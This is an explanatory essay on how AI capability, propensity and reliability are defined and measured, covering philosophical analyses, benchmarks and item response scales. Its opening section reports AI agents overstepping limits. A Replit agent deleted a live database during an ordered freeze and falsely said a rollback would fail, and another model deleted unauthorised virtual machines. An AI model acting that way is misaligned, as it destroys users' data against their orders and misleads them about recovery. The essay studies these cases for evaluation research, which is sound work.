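# Capability and reliable instruction-following: how they are defined and measured in arguments about AI risk

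## Three different claims: it can, it tends to, it always does

In discussions of artificial intelligence, capability is what a system can do under suitable conditions, whether or not it does it in ordinary use. Reliability is how consistently the system behaves as it should when someone repeats or rewords a task or changes the surroundings. Instruction-following is doing what an instruction asks because the instruction asks it. Researchers, companies and governments try to measure these properties to judge how dangerous a system is and how much work people can safely hand over to it. Everyday speech often doesn't distinguish them, so calling an assistant "capable" may mean that it once solved a hard problem, that it usually does what its user wants, or that it never fails its user.

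### A deleted database

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days that month building an application on Replit, an online platform where users describe a goal in ordinary language and an AI agent writes and runs the code. Lemkin had put the project under a "code and action freeze", an order to change nothing, but the agent deleted the live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the deleted data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to SaaStr's own account, the agent had been given eleven separate warnings in capital letters. It had also ignored a standing instruction to show every proposed change before making it, according to SFist (2025). When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had panicked at empty query results and that a rollback would not work. The rollback claim was false, and Lemkin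 recovered the data by hand.

The agent could apparently have obeyed, since leaving a database alone takes no skill, but it did need some skill to keep track of the order through a very long session and recognise that a given command would break it. SaaStr adds that the application used a single database for both testing and live data, which its users had not realised. Confusion about which data was live is a poor excuse for an agent ordered to change nothing at all, though it might excuse one ordered to protect live data.

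It is harder to say whether the agent was disposed to obey. One deletion is weak evidence of a tendency, but according to SaaStr the agent also kept making unauthorised code changes during the freeze, and repeated violations are stronger evidence. The agent's statements about panicking should carry almost no weight, because it also made the false statement about the rollback.

Lemkin's session doesn't show how often the agent would obey over many runs. The screenshots he posted could have come from an agent that breaks a freeze one time in ten or from one that breaks it one time in ten thousand. To estimate the rate, somebody would have to put the same agent in the same position a few hundred times and count how often it obeys.

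Later accidents that also destroyed data seem to have had quite different causes. In September 2026 the coding agent Claude Code deleted roughly 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although its instructions were to modify only a test copy. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, attributes this to a Windows directory junction, a link that makes a folder stored in one place appear inside another, which led the agent to misjudge where the test copy ended. If that is right, the deletion resulted from a gap in the agent's competence and isn't evidence about its willingness to obey.

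OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes a case in which a user had authorised the deletion of three remote virtual machines. When GPT-5.6 Sol could not find machines with those names, it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and removed working files. Nothing in this episode suggests a lack of skill. OpenAI attributes this sort of conduct to overeagerness and a tendency to assume that anything the user has not clearly prohibited is allowed. Anthropic makes a stronger claim about its own model Mythos 5, which sometimes takes destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. The company says analyses of the model's internal workings indicate that "it is aware that these actions are transgressive".

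Public descriptions of AI failures often leave the cause open. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in an incident database, attributes the loss to the system's "malfunction and misalignment", which could mean that the tool broke or that it worked toward the wrong end. The alignment researcher Jan Leike draws a clearer distinction in *What is the alignment problem?* A system is capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it does the task as well as it could, so any failure is a problem of capability, alignment, or both. This helps diagnose a single failure, but it has no obvious place for a system that does the task nineteen times in twenty. A person giving such a system control of a database most needs to know about the one time in twenty that it fails.

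Replit responded by separating test data from live data, which did not depend on making the agent more obedient. According to Replit's documentation, the agent now cannot modify the production database. It reads live data through a read-only copy, and changes to the database's structure reach the live version only when the user publishes and approves them. "Can" therefore refers to access as well as skill here, and removing access protects the data whatever the agent tends to do. However, SaaStr doubted that the new measures would truly enforce a code freeze, and wherever an agent can still change code, the user is relying on it to comply.

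### Models, agents and tests

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each of many thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and runs again. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, often billions of numbers set during training.

In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next token in an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model fresh from this stage continues text. If it is given a question, it may answer it, or it may add five more questions, because many documents contain lists of questions. Later training, usually called post-training, makes the model respond to requests. Developers first tune it on instructions paired with good responses. They then apply reinforcement learning,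 in which the model makes attempts, a person or a program scores them, and the parameters shift toward whatever scored well. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describes how the company applied reinforcement learning to real coding tasks to produce codex-1, the model behind its coding agent Codex. The company wanted the model, among other things, to follow instructions precisely and to keep running tests until they pass. These aims can conflict. OpenAI suspects that greater persistence is part of why GPT-5.6 Sol oversteps its instructions more often than the model before it.

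Post-training can also target a single habit. OpenAI noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during a task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning was used to address this. A simulated user made conflicting edits, and the model earned a reward if it did not revert them. Presumably the model could leave edits alone before this, and the reward changed how often it did. Improvements in ability also increasingly come from post-training, according to the International AI Safety Report as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, so pretraining is not the only source of a model's abilities.

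The same input can give different outputs because the program usually draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Developers control the draw with a setting called temperature, T. If the model gives token i the score z_i, the probability of choosing it is

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the weaker one comes up about 12% of the time at temperature 1 and about 2% at temperature 0.5. One unlikely token early on can change the rest of the answer and, when the answer includes commands to a computer, the actions taken. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the program always takes the top token, removes most of the variation but often not all of it. Computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition can vary with how busy the server is, so a different token may come out on top when the scores are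 nearly tied. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists this rounding effect and sensitivity to the wording of a request as known sources of inconsistency.

The prompt is the text that goes into the model. It includes the user's message and usually a good deal that the user never sees, such as standing instructions from the developer, earlier conversation, and the contents of files. A scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A model on its own can't delete a file, for example. It writes a command, a scaffold with the necessary access runs the command and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues from there. Model and scaffold together make an agent, which can carry out a task of many steps. Claims about what "the model" can or will do are therefore often claims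 about a particular combination of model, prompt, scaffold and permissions.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. An evaluation consists of running a system under stated conditions and recording what it does, with or without a benchmark. It measures performance on particular tasks under those conditions, and claims about capability, tendency or reliability are inferred from that performance. Which inference is reasonable depends largely on the conditions and the scoring rule.

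OpenAI's scoring rules can vary even within one document. For the hacking puzzles in its GPT-5.3-Codex tests, OpenAI counted a puzzle as solved if the model succeeded at least once in twelve attempts, which suits a test of what the model can do. For a second set of tasks, attacks on web applications, it wanted to measure consistency, so it used the success rate of a single attempt, averaged over three runs. The model scored 90%. When judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, OpenAI counts a refusal to answer as a success, so that it doesn't mistake unwillingness for inability. The amount of computation also varies between tests. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured capabilities at the highest reasoning effort, to find an upper bound, and safety at the lowest settings, because those cover most ordinary use. Both choices make sense, but the two kinds of score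 describe the model under different conditions.

### Why arguments about risk need all three

Suppose a system can break into a well-defended network in 2% of attempts. It would be useless as a product, but an attacker who can try a hundred times and tell when an attempt has worked would have about an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^100), if the attempts are independent. (They may well not be, since a model that lacks necessary knowledge will fail every time.) This is why a dangerous ability matters even when a system seldom shows it, and why developers testing for such abilities look for the best performance they can get. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cyberattack without definitive evidence that it was, because it could not rule this out.

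If an agent respects the user's restrictions in 98% of ordinary jobs, the same arithmetic gives it only a 13% chance of getting through a hundred of them without a violation. In *New Paper*, a summary of their reliability study for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that high-stakes autonomous work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures cease to be a worry. They set a lower bar for tools whose output a person reviews. They also note that aviation has a much stricter target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The severity of failures matters too, but an average score counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database equally, as one failed task each.

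Some threats, however, require reliability as well as capability. OpenAI reviewed past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each had required both skill and consistent operation. It had earlier kept GPT-5.2-Codex out of its "High" category because the model lacked that consistency.

Tendencies matter most when no person is asking for the harm. If a thief misuses a model, the thief supplies the bad intention, so the argument has to show that the model is able to help and that its refusals can be bypassed. An argument that an agent will overstep its authority on its own has to show that the agent tends to do so when it could just as well do otherwise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets out to measure both "propensity and capability". In simulated workplaces full of ambiguous instructions, where there was always a safe way to complete the task, GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive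 action in 2.9% of cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra in none. Sol's rate also fell to zero when OpenAI added instructions about when to stop and ask for the user's approval, so the tendency depended on the prompt as well as the model.

OpenAI warns that finding no failures in its own tests of obeying restrictions does not establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere. Transformer quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who is more suspicious, as not finding it "encouraging" that several specific kinds of misbehaviour dropped from a high rate to about zero between one model and the next. Such a drop is good news about the tested behaviours, but a risk argument also depends on how much of the improvement extends to untested situations, which remains an open question.

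| Claim | Evidence it needs | A typical sentence that blurs it |
|---|---|---|
| It can (capability) | A genuine success under favourable conditions; to show that it cannot, failure despite serious efforts to bring the ability out | "It deleted the database after we told it not to, so it can't follow instructions." |
| It tends to (propensity) | What it does across many varied situations in which it was able to act either way | "It knows how to deceive people, so it will deceive its users." |
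| It always does (reliability) | Many repeated runs, with rewordings and changed conditions, and a record of how often and how badly it fails | "The agent can manage our live database, so we can leave it to get on with it." |

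## What it means to say that a model can do something

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines capabilities as the range of tasks or functions a system can perform, and how competently it can perform them. This is a sensible working definition, but it leaves the word "can" unexplained. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin try to explain it in *What is it for a machine learning model to have a capability?* (2024). They draw on a long debate about human abilities without assuming that a model has a mind or is an agent. People already use "can" this way when they say that a warmer atmosphere can hold more moisture. Harding and Sharadin want to explain general abilities, as in "Jian can hit a home run", which may be true even if Jian has no chance of hitting one off the next pitch.

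### Repeated success

Nobody can observe an ability directly, so an evaluator has to choose particular problems, which Harding and Sharadin call queries, and decide what counts as success on each. For the ability to add two-digit numbers, a query is a pair such as 23 and 34, and success is the output 57. An evaluator can choose poorly. In Harding and Sharadin's running example, the question is whether a man named Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries, and testing him on Yuan vases would give only indirect evidence. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what its designers want to measure.

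To have an ability, a model must succeed over a range of queries, and the steadier its success, the better the evidence. The result of one query under one set of conditions isn't enough, because a model can succeed by chance. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with an imaginary program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random, all with equal probability. UNIFORM could give any answer a language model could give. If its vocabulary had 100,000 tokens and "57" was one of them, its first token would be the right answer to 23 + 34 about once in 100,000 attempts, even though it can't add.

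*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on what reinforcement learning adds to a model's reasoning, defines a task as within a model's capability if the model's chance of solving it, on a given computing budget, reaches a threshold. The task is out of reach if that chance is practically zero. The threshold makes reliability part of the definition by excluding lucky guesses. Harding and Sharadin do not specify a number.

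Steady success in this sense is narrower than the reliability users care about. The evaluator picks the conditions, and a model that does very well under them may still do badly when a user words the request carelessly.

### Competence and performance

A model may fail a whole batch of queries that it could have answered. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, what the speaker actually says when tired, distracted or short of memory. Cognitive scientists now apply the distinction well beyond language. For example, someone who can identify porcelain still has that ability when the light is too dim to use it.

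Some people object to talk of a language model's "knowledge", so Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction between performance and competence without that word. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They complain that language model researchers rightly doubt whether a good score shows competence, but tend to accept a bad score as showing a lack of it.

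Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways to test whether a model is sensitive to the difference between "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". A researcher can ask the model which sentence is better English, or check which sentence it assigns the higher probability. Hu and Frank found that the probabilities gave different and often better results. Judging grammar when asked is an extra task, and a model can be bad at it while still tracking grammar well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about tests of whether a model can follow another person's false belief. A model that has only been pretrained may be unable to answer in the required format and still give the right completion the higher probability.

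Too little computation can also hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that refines its internal state over repeated passes before it produces a word. The model had to fill a gap in a sentence about glow sticks that were too big for some jars. It favoured the wrong word after a few passes and the right one after more, with no change to its parameters. Sometimes a model shows an ability only when asked. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) reports that three models which did not ordinarily offer non-causal solutions to problems produced them in 80–87% of trials when the prompt called for them. This exploratory check had only 90 trials, so it is evidence that the ability exists but weak evidence of how widely it extends.

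*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) reasonably proposes that a failure shows a model lacks an ability only when no equally good explanation of the failure is consistent with the model having that ability. For example, language models were once notorious for miscounting the letters in "strawberry". A model may receive that word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters, so the mistake has more to do with the form of the input than with poor reasoning.

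An evaluator could excuse any failure by saying that the model was competent but something got in the way. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out a double standard, in which people overlook human slips but hold a model's slips against it, though it allows that the right correction may be to start counting the human slips too. It seems reasonable to expect an evaluator who blames an obstacle to name it, and preferably to remove it and show that the performance improves.

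### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Reliability and competence together suggest a definition in which a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds across the queries under some set of background conditions, such as a prompt and a sampling setting. Harding and Sharadin call this the orthodox analysis and suspect that most machine learning practitioners have it in mind. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) similarly defines capability as whatever the system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. This definition deliberately excludes intent and other unobservable mental properties.

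Harding and Sharadin reject the orthodox analysis because a model can succeed reliably by coincidence, a problem familiar to philosophers of human ability. *Ability and Possibility* criticises the classical view, on which people are able to do whatever is possible given the facts about them and their surroundings, because it would count a fluke as proof of an ability. Kevin might sort every vase correctly because he has seen them all before with their labels on, or because he is separating the battered vases from the well-kept ones on a day when all the battered ones happen to be forgeries.

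The best-documented case in machine learning concerns BERT, a language model from 2018, and the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested a suspicion that models were using a shortcut, answering that the second sentence follows whenever all its words appear in the first. In the standard training set, 2,158 examples fit the shortcut and only 261 contradicted it, which encouraged models to use it. The paper used templates to generate 30,000 new sentence pairs, half of which the shortcut gets wrong.

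BERT scored 84% on the ordinary test but 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". A score of 0% is far more informative than 50%, because a model that was guessing would be right about half the time. People recruited online also found the new pairs fairly hard, scoring 76%, but they did about equally well whether or not the second sentence followed from the first, so they probably weren't using shared words as a shortcut.

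BERT had done well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require telling a subject from an object, so it already had the relevant grammar. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like those in the new test to its training data, an increase of about 8%, it performed very well on that test. They concluded that the original training data had not made clear how grammar bears on inference. But when they left certain sentence types out of the extra training, BERT handled some of them well and scored 0% on others.

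Memorisation causes the same problem. Harding and Sharadin cite work by Emre Kıcıman and colleagues, who tested causal reasoning in GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and found that it had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect questions.

BERT did not succeed reliably once the queries were varied enough, and a model that has memorised a test will fail on fresh questions. A defender of the orthodox analysis could therefore reasonably reply that evaluators may only need better queries. I think this reply fails in cases where the success comes from the prompt rather than the model.

 

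Suppose an evaluator states the correct sum in the prompt before each question and tells the model to repeat it. The model will then answer correctly for every pair of numbers, including pairs nobody has ever written down. No choice of questions will reveal that it isn't doing any addition.

### The conditional analysis

Harding and Sharadin revive an idea that philosophers have discussed since the early twentieth century, that a person can do whatever they would do if they tried. On their account, a model can do a task if, in some set of background conditions, its output reliably succeeds across the queries when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task.

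Harding and Sharadin state their analysis in words, but its difference from the orthodox analysis is easier to see in symbols. Let B be a set of background conditions and r the success rate the evaluator requires.

Orthodox: for some B, P(success | B) ≥ r

Conditional: for some B, P(success | attempt, B) ≥ r

"Trying" is shorthand here for being directed at the task, and doesn't imply will or desire. Saying that a model is trying to add means that the description "it is adding" predicts its outputs across altered inputs better than any rival description does.

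This leads to a behavioural test with two conditions. The output should change when someone changes the input in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. The output need not be correct, so a model can try to add and get the sum wrong.

Take a model that has just answered 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" It could have given the same answer if the prompt had first told it to output 57 whatever the question, or to output a random number between 50 and 60. The expected results of the test separate the three cases:

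| Prompt | Change 23 to 24 | Write "plus" for "+" | Best explanation of the 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | Output changes to 58 | Output stays at 57 | Adding |
| The question after an order to output 57 | Output stays at 57 | Output stays at 57 | Repeating the number in the order |
| The question after an order to pick a random number from 50 to 60 | Output probably changes, but not reliably to 58 | Output probably changes | Picking a number at random |

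An evaluator can check the rival explanations the same way. If the model is only repeating the number in the order, changing that number to 61 should make the model output 61.

Harding and Sharadin turn the analysis into a protocol:

1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions.
3. Run every query under each set and record the outputs.
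4. Apply a test for trying, chosen in advance, and discard the outputs that fail it.
5. Count successes among the outputs that remain. If the model reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions, it has the ability. If there is no such set, it doesn't.

Step 4 removes successes that came from copying and failures in which the model was doing something else, such as refusing. Harding and Sharadin use this to explain what safety training does to a model. Training on human preferences makes the model much less likely to try to write hate speech, but it mostly doesn't affect how well the model would do if it tried. They describe prompting in similar terms. A few worked examples in the prompt help get the model to attempt the right task, whereas a request to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

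### Where the model ends

Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the function that its trained parameters compute. Everything else, including the program that splits text into tokens, the sampling rule, the developer's hidden instructions and any tools, counts as background conditions. They admit that this is largely a convention. As a rule of thumb, they treat a feature as part of the model if evaluators hold it fixed in every test. They would also say that a sufficiently complicated scaffold creates a new model.

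They also count a model that has been trained further as a new model, which seems strict. But if very little training brings out a skill, they accept that as indirect evidence that the original model had it. The 2021 paper on OpenAI's first Codex model includes a similar idea in its definition of "capable".

Whether a system can do something can depend on where we draw its boundary. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) considers a program that writes prompts for a language model, checks its drafts against tests and decides whether to try again. The prompts and checks are part of the system's own work if the system is the whole workflow, but they are outside help if it is the language model alone. A language model combined with a calculator in its scaffold can multiply fifty-digit numbers. If we treat the calculator as a background condition, the model's parameters seem able to do it too,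 which few people would accept.

This problem arose in a dispute over whether language models can reason by analogy. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that models did worse on letter puzzles that used a shuffled alphabet, and concluded that they lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which those models did poorly unless they could run code. An evaluator should supply a code interpreter before drawing conclusions about analogy if the interpreter is a legitimate background condition, but if it is a separate system, success with it shows little about the model. Millière and Rathkopf agree with Webb at least that counting is a different skill from analogy and that the test penalised models for lacking it.

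Harding and Sharadin say that when a content filter catches every piece of dangerous text before a user sees it, the model keeps its general ability to produce that text, but the filtered system lacks it. This matters because a customer gets only the filtered system, while a thief who copies the model's parameters gets the ability.

For some systems, the natural unit to evaluate is larger than any one model. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) treats abilities as dispositions to succeed that appear in many different ways, and argues that evaluators should not decide in advance whether to look for them in a part of a system or in the whole. For example, tests of single drones may reveal little about what a swarm can do.

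Sunehag would add a limit on resources. He says that a system knows how to solve a task if it can produce a solution within a given budget of work and with a given amount of outside information. The budget matters more as developers spend more on single problems. In September 2026, by OpenAI's account, roughly 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours and used about 130 billion output tokens to prove that a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. If so, the system could prove the theorem, but saying that "the model can prove it" would badly mislead somebody planning to ask the model once. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) builds on Harding and Sharadin's distinctions to recommend that evaluators identify the system, including its version and any further training, and separately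 report the settings, tools and computing budget.

### Problems with the conditional analysis

UNIFORM, the random program, is a problem again because its output changes whenever anyone rewords the question. It therefore almost never counts as trying to add, and step 4 discards nearly everything. If there are no attempts at all, "if it tries, it succeeds" is never false, so on a literal reading UNIFORM can do anything. Harding and Sharadin discuss a related case, a model so thoroughly trained that no prompt could get it to try to write hate speech. They suggest adopting a solution from *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016), in which "John can swim across the river" means that some action is practically available to John such that, if he tries to do it, he swims across. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin propose measuring availability by the probability of the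 outputs that would amount to the action. This seems to solve the problem with UNIFORM, since it never has more than a remote chance of producing a correct sum.

Kearl and Wallace (2024), in *Agentive modals and agentive modality*, doubt that any such repair will work. They argue that even the best recent accounts assume the ability to perform basic actions, and so can't explain what ability is. This objection is serious for a theory of human agency, but it matters less to an evaluator, who wants to sort models correctly and can often read the probability of a token directly from the model.

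In practice, step 4 may also leave too few outputs to estimate the failure rate well. If 20 outputs out of 1,000 pass and all 20 are correct, the true failure rate among attempts could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Those 20 may also come from the easier queries. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of queries.

The behavioural test can also discard genuine errors, making a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model really does add but is right only 60% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over ten nearby numbers. An evaluator rewords each question once and keeps the output if the answer stays the same. If the errors are independent, about 38% of the outputs survive, and about 96% of those are correct, because two correct answers always match and two wrong ones seldom do. This is a fault in the test, not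 in Harding and Sharadin's definition, and they offer the test as only one way to apply it. Comparing the spread of answers over many runs would probably work better than comparing single answers.

Another question is whether behaviour can ever settle what an output is directed at. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a model could store every sum in a table and pass the behavioural test perfectly. Harding and Sharadin would apparently accept that this model can add two-digit numbers, since they say that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase, he would be able to detect forgeries that way. Millière and Rathkopf say that a giant table of sums is not competence, because it is useless for new cases. But two-digit addition has no new cases, and both would say that the model fails with three-digit numbers, so they disagree mostly about how wide a task the word "addition" covers.

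For most tasks, nobody can test every case, and two explanations may fit all the observed behaviour. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, examines the strict rule that behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive ability unless some theoretical feature of the system justifies the inference. Harding and Sharadin are less strict, but they agree that an evaluator may have to look inside the model. *XCOMPS* (2025), a test of conceptual knowledge in several languages, goes further and ranks the methods, with answers to direct questions measuring performance, internal activations measuring competence, and sentence probabilities falling somewhere between. This ranking is too neat because, as Millière and Rathkopf warn, researchers can extract a feature from a network even when it contributes little to what the network does.

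Finally, someone has to choose the threshold r. Harding and Sharadin note that for harmful abilities, such as producing hate speech, a single success may be cause for concern. The system from the previous section that breaks into a network in 2% of attempts would count as unable to do it at any ordinary threshold, although an attacker with a hundred tries could expect about two successes. Two evaluators with the same data can therefore disagree about what a model "can" do because they disagree about how much harm a success or failure would do. Reporting the success rate and the conditions avoids some of this disagreement, and statistical theories of capability place systems on a scale instead of classing them as able or unable.

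### Definitions without trying

Other writers, including the linguist and philosopher Paolo Santorio, try to explain ability without the idea of an attempt. In *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, he argues that a claim that someone is able to do something presupposes, roughly, that a state of that person is causally sufficient for doing it. This account suits machines well, but it isn't obvious how it would exclude BERT's shortcut, which was also a state of the system that caused correct answers.

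*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of test items that share conditions and call for similar operations. A group can include items from several benchmarks, and two questions from one benchmark may test different capabilities. Grouping items this way might have helped with BERT, which scored 84% on the ordinary test but zero on sentence pairs with subject and object swapped. But someone has to think of the right group, and McCoy and colleagues had to suspect BERT's shortcut before they could build the items that revealed it.

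The most developed alternative is Freiesleben's (2026) *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, which compares three accounts of construct validity from psychology. Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the property really exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this is too demanding for language models, because research on their inner workings has mainly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours and nothing as broad as reasoning. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score. Freiesleben finds this reasonable but limited, because it leaves open what the test measures.

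Freiesleben prefers Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 account, in which a property gets its meaning from a network of relations to other properties. In his example network, reasoning is correlated with working memory, as in a leading theory of human intelligence, and independent of emotional intelligence. He proposes that researchers first write down such a network, then build tests for the narrow tasks that make up reasoning, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and combine the results into a score. They would then check across many models whether the reasoning score rises with the working memory score and is unrelated to the emotional intelligence score.

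If the correlations differ from what the theory predicts, either the test or the theory is flawed, and the data alone don't show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first. He concedes that a network drawn from human psychology may not fit language models. He still thinks it is the right place to start, because people who hear that a model can "reason" will expect of it what they would expect of a person who can.

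This approach fills a gap in Harding and Sharadin's account, which takes the choice of queries as given and includes little about what would make a set of puzzles a test of reasoning. The approach is much less useful for narrow abilities, because correlations across a leaderboard won't show whether one particular model can write a convincing phishing email.

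## Putting capability on a scale

Many arguments about AI risk concern "highly capable" systems in general, or how fast systems are becoming more capable. Both kinds of argument depend on capability being a quantity that one system can have more of than another, and perhaps twice as much of.

### Success across all environments

The AI theorists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected many definitions of intelligence and in 2007 proposed their own: an agent's intelligence is its ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They also wrote it as a formula:

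Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Each μ is an environment, a program that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

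Nobody can calculate Υ, because the sum covers infinitely many environments and no general procedure finds the shortest program for each. It still has some appeal as a definition because it doesn't refer to human beings. It also fits the usual reason for worrying about capable systems, which is that an agent that can achieve its goals in most environments could also achieve a destructive one.

The problem with this measure is that changing the weights can change which agent scores higher. Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A scores 0.9 in the first and 0.3 in the second, and agent B scores 0.5 and 0.6. If the first environment has three quarters of the weight, A's total is 0.75 and B's is about 0.53. If the second has three quarters, B leads by about 0.58 to 0.45. Legg and Hutter's weights depend on program length, which depends on the programming language, and a language with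 a built-in command for chess makes chess a very simple environment. Hutter and Jan Leike concluded in 2015 that this dependence on the language makes the measure subjective.

Favouring simple environments is also an odd choice for a risk argument. A hospital's computer network would take an enormous program to specify, so it would get almost no weight. "Highly capable" therefore stays undefined until someone says which environments matter and how much. The formula also doesn't measure whether anyone could get the agent to adopt a particular goal, which a prospective user would want to know.

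### Ability as a hidden number

In practice, evaluators replace the infinite list of environments with a test, whose designers pick the questions. Taking the average score gives each question the same weight. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that even this commits the evaluator to a theory of what it means to be capable. That theory is classical test theory, from early twentieth-century psychology, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error and every question as equally informative.

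Item response theory, another import from psychology, drops that assumption. It treats ability as a hidden number that makes success more or less likely:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The test-taker's ability is θ, and the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale, is b. When the two are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The question's discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. A model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if a = 1 and 95% of the time if a = 3, so a question with the higher value separates strong models from weak ones much better.

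A program estimates θ, a and b by searching for the values that make the actual pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. Jo and Wilson point out that two models can answer the same number of questions correctly and still get different ability estimates, because a correct answer counts for more on a question with high discrimination.

The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. It uses the same formula with whole benchmarks in place of questions, to give a model's expected score on each benchmark. Suppose a = 1 throughout, and an older model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one. The hard benchmark must then be two units more difficult. If no model had taken both, we couldn't work out the distance between them. A newer model scores 88% on the hard benchmark, which puts it two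 units above that benchmark and four above the older model. The formula predicts that it would score 98% on the easy benchmark, where it would be difficult to distinguish from other strong models.

The units are arbitrary. *General capability* (Lewis 2026) reports that Epoch first scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and now scores it at 150, entirely because it changed its conventions. On the current scale, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval of about 152 to 158. It also finds that the best score rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before, speeding up in April 2024, around when reasoning models arrived.

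Jo and Wilson have a more basic worry about borrowing these methods. Theories of human testing treat mistakes as random noise around a stable ability, which is reasonable enough for people. A language model's mistakes also depend systematically on the wording of the question, the sampling settings and the surrounding text. They would write the score on question i as

φ_i = θ_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + ε_i,

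where s, r and g are the shifts due to wording, settings and context, and only ε is random. A benchmark usually has just one wording per question. If a model does ten points worse on tersely worded questions and the whole benchmark is terse, running it a hundred times yields a very precise estimate of the wrong number. The usual theories can be adapted, but only by assuming that the effects of wording average out to zero over the ways people would naturally ask, and an evaluator who uses a single wording has no way to average over them.

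When Jo and Wilson applied several theories to the same benchmark results, they got systematically different readings. They don't choose among the theories, but ask evaluators to write down their assumptions on an "Evaluation Card". A score can still be meaningful without a card, because someone who only wants to know which of two models answered more of these questions correctly can count the correct answers. A theory becomes necessary when the claim extends to other questions, as it always does in arguments about risk.

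### Tasks measured in human time

An ability of 150 is hard to picture. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the methods page of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person needs to do the task.

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The agent then tries each task six times, and reviewers check for runs in which it gamed the scoring. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In symbols,

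P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where t is the task's length in human time, h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. This is the item response formula with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

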